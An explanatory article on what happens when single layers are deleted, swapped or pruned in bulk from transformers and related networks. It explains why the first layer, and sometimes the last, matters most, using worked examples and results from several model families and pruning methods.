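# Why embeddings, first layers and last layers dominate layer-deletion results in transformers

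## What does it mean to delete a layer from a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. The text passes in order through a stack of layers, which have a similar structure but different learned weights. In a layer-deletion experiment, researchers take a trained model, skip one layer, change nothing else, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Some do this to make models smaller and faster, others to find out what each layer contributes. Both groups have found that skipping any one of a few layers at the ends of the stack makes the predictions much worse, while skipping any one of many middle layers makes little difference.

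### The path of one token

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and the model has to predict what follows. For the final "the", the model first looks up a row in the embedding, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, that vector has 768 numbers. It becomes the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. (GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, also adds a vector for the token's place in the text.)

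Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. For each token, the attention part reads from the residual streams of that token and the ones before it, then writes a result into that token's stream. This is how information about the cat can reach the final "the". The MLP part is a small network that transforms each token's vector without access to the others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no computing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

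After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called tied embeddings. The Pythia models, a research suite ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., *Pythia*, 2023), use a separate matrix for each.

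Write x(l) for the stream as it enters layer l, counting layers from 0, and f_l for everything that layer l computes. Then

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

and, for a model with L layers, unrolling this step by step gives

x(L) = x(0) + Σ f_l(x(l)), with l running from 0 to L − 1.

The final vector is the embedding plus one term per layer. The embedding term alone can predict some next tokens. Elhage and colleagues explain that in a model with no layers, the embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so the model can at best predict the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Deeper models still contain this direct path.

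Deleting a layer removes one term from a sum of 32 or 80, but it can also change the later terms, because each layer's input contains the outputs of all the layers before it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, using the same equations.

The equations are this simple because of where current models apply normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Layer normalisation takes a vector v, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β: γ(v − μ)/σ + β. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition. In the pre-norm design, each attention or MLP part receives a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself passes on unscaled until one last normalisation just before the unembedding. *On Layer Normalization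 in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two designs. GPT-2 is pre-norm, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the design as a prevalent choice. Some newer models also normalise each part's output, but the equations still hold because f_l includes that step.

A pre-norm layer responds only to the proportions within the residual stream, because normalisation turns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into the same vector. An addition of fixed size therefore changes the input to later layers less when the stream is larger, and the stream tends to grow with depth.

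Models also differ in how the two parts of a layer, attention and the MLP, connect. In GPT-2 they run in sequence, so attention takes x(l) as input and adds its output to it, and the MLP then takes the updated stream as input. In Pythia they run in parallel, so both take x(l) as input and the layer adds both outputs to x(l). *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier model with the parallel design, writes the layer as x + Attn(LN1(x)) + FF(LN2(x)), where FF is the MLP and LN1 and LN2 are normalisations. The parallel design was meant to improve efficiency, and it had raised throughput by 15% in one earlier code base.

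Whether the MLP runs in parallel with attention or after it matters little in most layers, but at layer 0 it determines what the MLP can compute. Pythia's first MLP receives only the token embedding, so its output depends only on the current token, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) observe in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. GPT-2's first MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added information from the context.

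### What a deletion removes

To delete layer l is to connect x(l) directly to layer l+1. In a pre-norm model this amounts to leaving the layer in place and setting the outputs of both its parts to zero: f_l becomes 0, and x(l+1) = x(l). Lad and colleagues perform their deletions this way. The recipe needs only a residual stream, not attention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model of a different design, by zeroing what each layer adds. (Zero is one choice of replacement among several; the layer's average output is another.)

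Zeroing a layer's output is not equivalent to skipping the layer in the original post-norm design, because the layer would still normalise the stream. The equivalence also requires both the attention and MLP outputs to be zero. Zeroing only the attention output changes the input to the same layer's MLP in GPT-2 but not in Pythia, so attention-only ablations in the two families are not quite the same experiment.

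Deleting layer l removes its term from the residual stream and also changes the terms that later layers add. Layer l+1 was trained on inputs of the form x(l) + f_l(x(l)), but now it receives x(l). Its output changes, so layer l+2 receives a stream with one term missing and another altered, and the changes continue through the remaining layers to the unembedding.

Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, call this a distribution shift and tested how much of the damage a simple patch could undo. They replaced a quarter of the layers in each of four models with linear maps that approximate those layers' outputs, without retraining anything else. In the most favourable case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, deletion alone had cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 71.0% to 43.3%, and the patch raised it to 59.1%. On Vicuna-7B the patch helped little, and with one choice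 of layers it lowered accuracy by a further 4.4 points. The patch both supplies the missing term and corrects the later layers' inputs, so the recovery does not show whether the missing term or the altered inputs had done more harm.

### A three-layer example

A small numerical example shows the two kinds of damage. In it, a single number replaces the whole vector, there is no normalisation, and the final value is the score of the correct next token. The embedding is 1. Layer 0 adds 3, whatever its input. Layers 1 and 2 each add half of their input. With no layer deleted, the residual stream takes the values 1, 4, 6 and 9.

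| Run | Embedding | Layer 0 adds | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Final value | Direct loss | Indirect loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | – | – |
| Without layer 0 | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Without layer 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Without layer 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Deleting layer 0 removes the 3 that it added, which is the direct loss. Layer 1 now receives 1 instead of 4, and layer 2 receives 1.5 instead of 6, so they add 1.5 and 2.25 less than before, for an indirect loss of 3.75. Layers 0 and 2 each add 3 in the intact run, but deleting layer 0 lowers the output by 6.75, compared with 3 for layer 2.

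The indirect loss can also offset the direct loss. Suppose layer 2 instead added whatever brings the total to 9. The intact run would look the same, and deleting layer 1 would not change the result, because an indirect loss of minus 2 would cancel the direct loss of 2. Real models do this partially, which researchers call self-repair. In another respect, the example understates the damage that deletion can do. "Add half" gives a moderate answer for any input, but training does not ensure that a real layer will do so for inputs that never occurred during training.

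McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define two effects of ablating a component in *The Hydra Effect*. To measure the total effect, they replace the component's output and let everything after it recompute. To measure the direct effect, they replace the output but hold all other components at the values they had in the intact model. They measured both on 1,209 factual prompts in a 32-layer model of the Chinchilla family, treating attention and MLP parts separately and using outputs from other prompts as replacements instead of zeros. Ablations in early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while in the very late layers only the direct effect was sizable. The early layers in that model therefore influence predictions almost entirely through the layers that follow.

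Adding up contributions to the logits gives the exact effect of a deletion only if the final normalisation divides by the same number before and after, and deleting a layer changes that number. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that zeroing one attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M can shrink the residual stream by around 5%. A whole layer of that model contains twelve heads and an MLP, so deleting one may have a larger effect.

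### Measuring the damage

Experimenters judge a deletion by how it changes the model's predicted probabilities, which they summarize in several ways. Next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as guessing uniformly among ten tokens. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right, either by assigning the highest probability to the correct option or by writing out an answer.

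*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes these measures of capability from measures of distance, which compare the altered model's predictions with the original's, whether or not either is right. KL divergence is a measure of distance. If p is the intact model's probabilities and q is the altered model's, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Lad and colleagues report both KL divergence and a coarser measure, the fraction of positions at which the most probable token is unchanged.

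Measures of a deletion's effect can disagree because next-token loss depends only on the probability of the true token, top predictions and multiple-choice accuracy depend only on which option ranks first, and KL divergence depends on every change in the distribution, good or bad. For example, three tokens might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the intact model and 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 after a deletion. The top prediction stays the same, and the KL divergence is about 0.11. If the third token is the one that comes next, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.39, so the damaged model does better on this token.

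### Position or learned function

In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Lad and colleagues tested, deleting layer 0 spread the predictions thinly over the vocabulary, and they lost most of their resemblance to the original ones. Deleting a single middle layer left most top predictions unchanged. The importance of the last layer varies from one model family to another.

One possible explanation is the layer's position. Deleting layer 0 changes the input of every other layer, and Gromov and colleagues predicted from this cascade alone that deleting shallow layers should do more harm than deleting deep ones. Deleting the last layer doesn't change any other layer's input, but no later layer can compensate for the loss. In the three-layer example, deleting the layer that adds 3 changes the output by 6.75 when that layer comes first and by 3 when it comes last.

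The other possible explanation is that training gave the first and last layers work that no other layer does. Lad and colleagues suspect this of layer 0, which they regard as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. In the example, the effect of deleting a layer also depends on what that layer does. If the first layer stays in place but adds 0.1 instead of 3, deleting it changes the output by only 0.225, even though two later layers depend on it. A deletion experiment on a trained model gives one number per layer, which reflects both the layer's position and its learned function.

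## What happens when a single layer is deleted or moved?

Researchers first deleted single layers from image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared residual networks with VGG, an older design. In VGG, each layer's output replaces its input, so a three-layer network computes f3(f2(f1(x))). In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does.

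Veit and colleagues trained a 15-layer VGG network and a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The residual network's layers form 54 removable blocks. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that the layers on either side of a missing one would still fit together. Then they removed one layer or block at a time from the trained networks and measured the classification error without retraining.

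Veit and colleagues expected both VGG and the residual network to fail, because removing a layer changes the inputs of all the later ones. With any one layer missing, VGG did no better than guessing. The residual network barely changed unless the missing block was one that downsamples (reduces the image's resolution), and even then the error rose only modestly. A 200-layer residual network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, behaved similarly, though its downsampling blocks tended to matter more. They used none of the training methods that drop random layers to make a network tolerant of such damage, so the tolerance came from ordinary training.

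Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks with compatible shapes raised the error smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

The contrast with VGG shows the importance of the skip connection, which carries a block's input around the block. Deleting a VGG layer gives the next layer an entirely different kind of input. In a residual network, as in a transformer, the next block still receives the sum of all earlier contributions, minus the deleted block's. But transformers have no downsampling blocks, so the 2016 results gave little indication of which transformer layers would be most harmful to delete.

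### The first test in a language model

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. They deleted each layer in turn and measured the next-token loss on held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Only layer 0 was crucial. They call the increase in perplexity from deleting any other layer, including the last, "nearly imperceptible". However, they published the losses as a chart, where a small increase would be hard to see next to the one for layer 0.

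They add that Veit and colleagues also found the first layer exceptionally important in residual networks, and suggest that this may be a general phenomenon. But Veit and colleagues mention only the downsampling blocks as exceptions when they describe their deletions, so their results on image classifiers are weak evidence for a general rule.

To a first approximation, each layer improves the prediction a little, including the layers whose deletion has little effect. For each layer of Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared the vector that the layer adds with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest. At every layer, the added vector pointed at least slightly against the gradient in 95% or more of cases. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, but for random vectors of this length it would seldom exceed 0.0006.

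### Deletions and swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lad and colleagues ran the deletion test on eight models and added a second test, in which they swapped two adjacent layers. They used four GPT-2 models, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 1.5 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with 24 or 32 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted every layer and swapped every adjacent pair, one at a time, and evaluated the resulting 232 deletions and 224 swaps on text from the Pile.

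A swap leaves every layer in the model but changes what two of them receive. Let u be the residual stream entering the first layer of the pair, and let a and b be the functions that the two layers compute. The intact model produces

u + a(u) + b(u + a(u))

and the swapped model produces

u + b(u) + a(u + b(u)).

Swapping two adjacent layers doesn't change the result if neither layer's output depends on what the other has added. In the three-layer example of the previous section, the intact model gives 9 and deleting layer 0 gives 2.25. Swapping layers 0 and 1 gives 6.75, because layer 1 adds 0.5 to the embedding of 1, layer 0 adds its usual 3, and layer 2 adds half of the resulting 4.5. In this example, the swap changes the output less than the deletion because every layer still contributes to the stream.

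In the middle of the real models, swapping two layers also did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute (their order does not matter), though they call for more experiments. Across both interventions, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without any fine-tuning. This range evidently excludes layer 0, where the damage was far greater. Even without layer 0, more than a quarter of the top predictions changed at the low end of the range.

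Layer 0 was an exception in every model, regardless of size or family. Deleting it or swapping it with layer 1 made the models spread probability across many tokens instead of getting stuck on one, so their predictions had very high entropy. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary size of GPT-2 or Pythia, are equally likely.

The swap at layer 0 is the more surprising result because no layer is missing, so the failure cannot be explained by the absence of one layer's computation. Layer 1 now receives the raw embedding, which it never did in training, and layer 0 receives the embedding plus layer 1's output. The model may fail because layer 1 cannot do anything useful with a raw embedding, or because layer 0 produces the wrong output when given anything other than a raw embedding. The experiment does not distinguish between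 these explanations.

Swapping the last two layers left GPT-2's predictions largely intact, but in some models it was catastrophic, much like intervening on layer 0. Lad and colleagues' main comparison covers only GPT-2 and Pythia, so the models that failed were presumably Pythia models. The researchers also measured accuracy on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). On these, they describe the damage at both the first and the last layer as generally catastrophic.

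These results need not conflict with those of Belrose and colleagues, who found that deleting the last layer of a Pythia model barely raised its loss. When the last layer is deleted, all the remaining layers still receive their normal inputs. After a swap, the second-to-last layer runs on a stream that already contains the last layer's output, and what it adds goes to the unembedding with no later layer to correct it. A model could therefore do well without its last layer and still fail when the last two layers change places. The measures also differ, since Belrose and colleagues report loss, while Lad and colleagues mainly report KL divergence and the share of unchanged top predictions.

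### Llama-2-7B

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped each layer of Llama-2-7B in turn and, separately, switched each layer with the next. The model has 32 layers of 202 million parameters each. Switching layers 5 and 6, for example, sends layer 4's output to layer 6, then to layer 5, then to layer 7. On a version of LAMBADA, the model was fairly robust to both changes except in the first few and last few layers. Sun and colleagues call the effect of skipping early layers catastrophic, but they don't use that word for the last layers.

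They also used cosine similarity to compare the residual stream at different depths. Streams from the middle of the model resembled one another, even when many layers separated them, but those near the two ends differed. In Llama-2-7B, the first two and last two layers differed from the rest. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, there were separate groups for layer 0, layers 1 to 3, and the final layer or two. A middle layer that moves by one place therefore gets an input similar to its usual one, but layer 1 does not when it swaps places with layer 0.

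In work from 2021 cited by Sun and colleagues, Bhojanapalli and colleagues deleted layers from image-classification transformers and found that losing the first few did substantial harm. This work predates Belrose and colleagues' Pythia experiment, which they had believed to be the first of its kind in a transformer. The image models take patches of an image as input, not words from a vocabulary, so the importance of early layers, including layer 0, cannot depend entirely on text.

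Sun and colleagues present their layer-by-layer results as curves. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, give perplexities for deletions in the same model, whose intact perplexity is 5.47. Of the 31 layers they could test, 21 raised perplexity by less than 0.5 when deleted individually. The smallest increase was 0.22, for layer 12. In next-token loss, increases of 0.5 and 0.22 in perplexity are about 0.09 and 0.04. Deleting layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, and these two layers also stood apart at the start of the model in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Deleting any of the remaining eight or so layers had an intermediate effect, so even in this model not every layer away from the start can be removed with little damage.

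Basu and colleagues do not identify the layer they could not test (their introduction puts the count at 21 of 32) and report no figure for the last layer. The nearest evidence is that removing two layers from the end raised perplexity to 6.99, compared with 6.02 for the least harmful pair.

They also looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which layers a model can lose. They added a small error to the residual stream and recorded how much each layer enlarged or shrank it relative to the stream. The measure ρ is the squared relative error after the layer divided by that before it, so a ρ of 1 means no change. Layer 0 had a ρ of 9.41 and layer 12 a ρ of 1.043. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the distance of ρ from 1 correlated only loosely with the damage from deletion, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Layer 1, for example, had a ρ of only 1.13, not far from layer 12's, yet deleting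 it ruins the model. On Mistral-7B, another 32-layer model, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

### Mamba and hybrid models

Layer 0 is also essential in a Mamba model, which has no attention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* studies a 370-million-parameter model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model needed both layer 0 and layer 39 for this task. Layer 39 is late but not last, with eight of the model's 48 layers after it. The task is narrow, so layer 39 may be essential for keeping track of names but not for predicting text in general.

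Hybrid models combine ordinary (full) attention with mechanisms whose computation grows more slowly with the length of the text. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested two small ones. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use one such mechanism, linear attention, and 6 use full attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 layers, each of which runs full attention in parallel with a Mamba-style state-space model (SSM). They skipped whole layers in Qwen, but in Falcon they zeroed only the attention output or only the SSM output of a layer and left the rest running, so the size of the damage is not comparable between the two models.

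The score for each ablation was the average drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. In Falcon, ablating the SSM component of the first layer reduced accuracy the most. In Qwen, the largest drop came from ablating layer 15, a full-attention layer well into the second half of the model, followed by layer 0. Ablating attention layers 3 and 7 and several of the early linear layers also caused relatively large drops. Late layers generally mattered less in both models.

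Qwen's layer 15 is the clearest exception to the usual ranking, and its depth alone would not explain this. One possible reason is that the model has only six full-attention layers, so each may do work that the others cannot take over. The choice of measure may also contribute. Random guessing still gets some multiple-choice answers right, so accuracy stops falling once the model is reduced to guessing, even if its predictions keep getting worse.

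Perplexity has no such floor, and layer 0 stands out on that measure. Borobia and colleagues ran five trials in which they removed six random layers from Qwen, whose intact perplexity is 7.6. The one trial that removed layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Five random trials are too few to rank layer 0 against layer 15, but they show how much a single early layer can dominate the outcome. Layer 0 also makes by far the largest change to the residual stream, adding a vector 1.98 times as long as the stream it receives, compared with an average of between 0.5 and 0.6 times for the other layers.

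In Falcon, Borobia and colleagues also removed one type of component from a third of the layers at a time. Removing the SSM components from the early third lowered accuracy on MMLU from 56.8% to 25.5%. Accuracy fell to 45.4% when they removed those in the middle third and to 53.8% for the late third. Removing attention produced a similar gradient on MMLU but not on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Removing it from the middle third lowered the GSM8K score from 40% to zero, while the score fell to 4% for the early third and 26% for the late third. The GSM8K scores are based on only 50 questions per ablation, but they are a reason to be cautious about calling middle layers dispensable based on one kind of test.

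The late layers had an effect that did not show up in the benchmarks. Borobia and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream at each layer, to compare predictions with and without a component. For the SSM component in layer 30, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was 32.0, which is very large. Across Falcon's components, however, this divergence had almost no correlation with the drop in accuracy.

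### Zeroing MLPs in Gemma 4

The damage from an ablation can also depend on which tokens it affects. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) investigated unstable gradients in Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer Google model that processes text and images in the same layers. The task was to locate a liver lesion in CT scans. As a side test, Lee zeroed the MLP outputs in layers 19 to 21, first for the image tokens only and then for the text tokens only.

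Without any ablation, the loss on the task was 0.653. Zeroing the MLP outputs in layers 19 to 21 raised it to only 0.697 for image tokens, but to 1.33 for text tokens. Zeroing the image-token outputs in layers 4 to 6 raised the loss to 1.27, while zeroing them in other layers in the middle of the model had about as little effect as in layers 19 to 21.

This intervention is weaker than deleting a layer, because attention still works and only some tokens lose their MLP outputs. The evidence also comes from a single medical task. Still, most deletion experiments report an average over all tokens, which could hide such a difference.

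### How consistent are the two ends?

Results for the first layer are much more consistent than results for the last. In the language models above, layer 0 is the most damaging layer to lose or among the most damaging, across several model families and three types of architecture. Results for the last layer vary partly because the models differ, as GPT-2 does from the models that failed in Lad and colleagues' swaps, and partly because several experiments treat "late" layers as a group and provide little information about the very last one.

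In the table below, a dash means that there is no separate result to compare.

| Model | Intervention | First layer | Middle layers | Last layer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 15 layers | Delete one layer | Chance level | Chance level | Chance level | Error on CIFAR-10 |
| Residual network, 54 blocks | Delete one block | No special effect reported | Little change, except at downsampling blocks | No special effect reported | Error on CIFAR-10 |
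| Pythia 6.9B | Delete one layer | Crucial | Nearly imperceptible | Nearly imperceptible | Loss on the Pile |
| GPT-2, four sizes | Delete one layer or swap two | Catastrophic | Most top predictions kept | Predictions largely kept after a swap | KL divergence, top predictions |
| Pythia, four sizes | Delete one layer or swap two | Catastrophic | Most top predictions kept | Swap presumably catastrophic in some sizes | KL divergence, top predictions |
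| Llama-2-7B | Skip one layer or switch two | Catastrophic when skipped | Fairly robust | Last few layers are sensitive | LAMBADA |
| Llama-2-7B | Delete one layer | Catastrophic, as is layer 1 | As little as +0.22 | – | Perplexity |
| Mamba, 48 layers | Delete one layer | Essential | – | Layer 39 essential, but it is not the last | Naming the indirect object |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Delete one layer | Second-largest drop | Largest drop, at layer 15 | Late layers generally matter less | MMLU and ARC-Challenge |
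| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Zero attention or SSM in one layer | Largest drop, for the SSM | Some attention components matter | Late layers generally matter less | MMLU and ARC-Challenge |
| Gemma-4-12B | Zero MLP outputs in layers 19–21 | – | +0.04 for image tokens, +0.68 for text tokens | – | Loss on a CT task |

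## Which layers can be pruned in bulk, and does the answer depend on the test?

To make a model smaller and faster, researchers usually remove many layers at once, which is called layer pruning. A model that can lose any single middle layer may still fail if it loses ten, because the distribution shift can grow with each deletion. There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from 32, so researchers can rarely test every combination. Most instead give each layer a score that takes little compute, remove the layers with the lowest scores, and test only the resulting model.

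### Two scores based on direction

The two standard scores measure how much layers change the direction of the residual stream. A layer counts as removable if the stream's direction is almost the same before and after it.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their score Block Influence (BI). For layer l it is

BI(l) = 1 − average of x(l) · x(l+1) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+1)‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the stream entering the layer and the stream leaving it, and the average is over the tokens of a sample text. Men and colleagues run the intact model on unlabelled passages from books, compute BI for every layer, and delete as many of the lowest-scoring layers as they want.

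Suppose a layer receives (3, 4) for one token and outputs (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and this token contributes 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the layer turns another token's (3, 4) into (6, 8), that token contributes 0 because only the length has changed. BI is the average over the two tokens, 0.02.

Gromov and colleagues score blocks of n consecutive layers instead of single layers. Their angular distance is

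d(x(l), x(l+n)) = (1/π) arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) )

They compute it at the last token of each text, the only one whose vector can depend on the whole text. The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. Between (3, 4) and (4, 3) the angle is 16.3 degrees, so the distance is 0.09. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the number n of layers to remove.
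2. Run the intact model on sample texts and compute the average distance across every block of n consecutive layers.
3. Find the block with the smallest distance, and call its first layer l*.
4. Remove layers l* to l*+n−1, so that the stream that used to enter layer l* now enters layer l*+n.
5. If necessary, heal the model with a small amount of fine-tuning (further training).

The two methods can choose different layers. In the next example, we want to remove two layers from a five-layer model. Its stream is two-dimensional, so one angle gives the stream's direction.

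| Layer | Direction on entry | Direction on exit | BI | Distance across this layer and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 60° | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 60° | 90° | 0.134 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 90° | 65° | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 65° | 75° | 0.015 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 75° | 120° | 0.293 | – |

The BI ranking removes layers 2 and 3. The angular-distance method removes layers 1 and 2, which have the smallest distance because layer 2 undoes most of layer 1's turn. Both methods keep layers 0 and 4, which turn the residual stream furthest, but neither measures the effect of removing them.

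In real models, the choices can be very similar. The nine layers with the lowest BI in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B were layers 21 to 29, a consecutive run near the end. In the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, the ten lowest were layers 26 to 35.

### How many layers can go

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers and tested them on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. They also tried healing the pruned models with QLoRA, a memory-efficient form of fine-tuning, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Healing raised accuracy modestly and let them remove slightly more layers before it collapsed.

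Healing had a much larger effect on next-token loss. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even through that point. A healed model can therefore be fairly good at predicting text and still do no better than chance on MMLU.

The angular distances were smallest across deep blocks, so this method mostly removes deep layers. Blocks that included the final layer had the largest or nearly the largest distance of any block of the same size, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that one should never drop the final layer. They note some exceptions to the general pattern. The last few layers, not just the final one, seem important in Phi-2 and for the largest blocks in Llama-2-7B, and the Qwen models also have some shallow blocks that barely change the direction of the residual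 stream.

These measurements suggested removing the deepest layers except the last one, a rule that needs no measurement. (Gromov and colleagues give the range as L−n to L−1, which spares the last layer only if the count starts at 1, although their equations count from 0.) When the rule was applied to Llama-2-70B without healing, accuracy soon fell to near chance, and even a little pruning raised the loss very rapidly. After healing, the results nearly matched those of the distance-based method. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the junction between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model anything new. The failure before healing also shows that keeping the last layer is not enough if its input comes from much earlier in the model than it did in training.

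### Different tests of the same pruned model

Removing layers can make a model's perplexity much worse without lowering its MMLU accuracy. Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a copy of Llama-2-7B with weights stored at lower precision. Perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, while MMLU accuracy went from 43.2% to 43.4%.

They also pruned the ordinary version of the model. MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but HellaSwag accuracy fell from 71.3% to 53.0%. The score on XSum, which tests one-sentence summaries of articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Llama-2-13B was more robust, and its XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6 with 10 of its 40 layers removed.

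The size of the XSum drop is uncertain. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an XSum score of 10.06 for Llama-2-7B pruned with the same BI method, but with a quarter of the layers removed, which would be 8 instead of 9, and with BI scores computed on a different sample text.

In Gromov and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-70B, accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any layers. They considered whether deep layers do work that reasoning requires, or matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test this, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning before it answered MMLU questions. Accuracy was again flat under moderate pruning, which favours the reasoning explanation. However, the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69% when it answered directly, so there was less accuracy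 to lose.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that which layers matter depends on whether the model has to write out its answer. They deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two compared the likelihoods of possible answers, and the third had the model write until it reached an answer. Under the likelihood measures, deleting the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the model had to write, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The benchmark was the same each time, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the result. The disagreement with Gromov and colleagues may be due to model size, since they tested at 70 billion parameters and this study tested at 8 billion.

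Song and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with one or four worked examples in the prompt. Deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) caused especially large drops, the worst of them more than 50 percentage points. Someone who scored only the likelihoods of MMLU answers would have had little reason to suspect that layer 35 mattered.

Pruning also harms arithmetic that takes a single token, so writing long answers cannot be the whole explanation either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the correct digit had the highest probability. After they removed a quarter of the layers from three models, average accuracy fell to 29%. In a longer solution, one pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Pruned models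 also made more errors in code, such as closing a square bracket with a round one.

In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Shrestha and colleagues found single layers whose deletion sharply lowered math and code scores while the text remained largely fluent. Repetitive text, a common symptom of pruning, therefore does not account for these failures. By contrast, Mistral-7B without layer 24 gave valid answers and then kept rambling.

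### What healing restores

Shrestha and colleagues then tried to restore the performance of their pruned models by fine-tuning each one on its intact version's answers to a large set of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers already in the dataset. With a quarter of its layers removed according to BI, Llama-3.1-8B regained 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests and 63% on four tests that require writing (GSM8K, XSum and two coding benchmarks).

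They also trained pruned models directly on GSM8K problems and updated all of the weights. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Healing can recover more accuracy than this. The pruned Llama had reached 60.1% on the same test after training on the broader data, even though that training updated fewer of its weights.

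Far more training after pruning did not close the gap in the one public model that Shrestha and colleagues could test. Its developers removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned this model further, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. The developers reported better results after several more stages of training, which the public version has not had.

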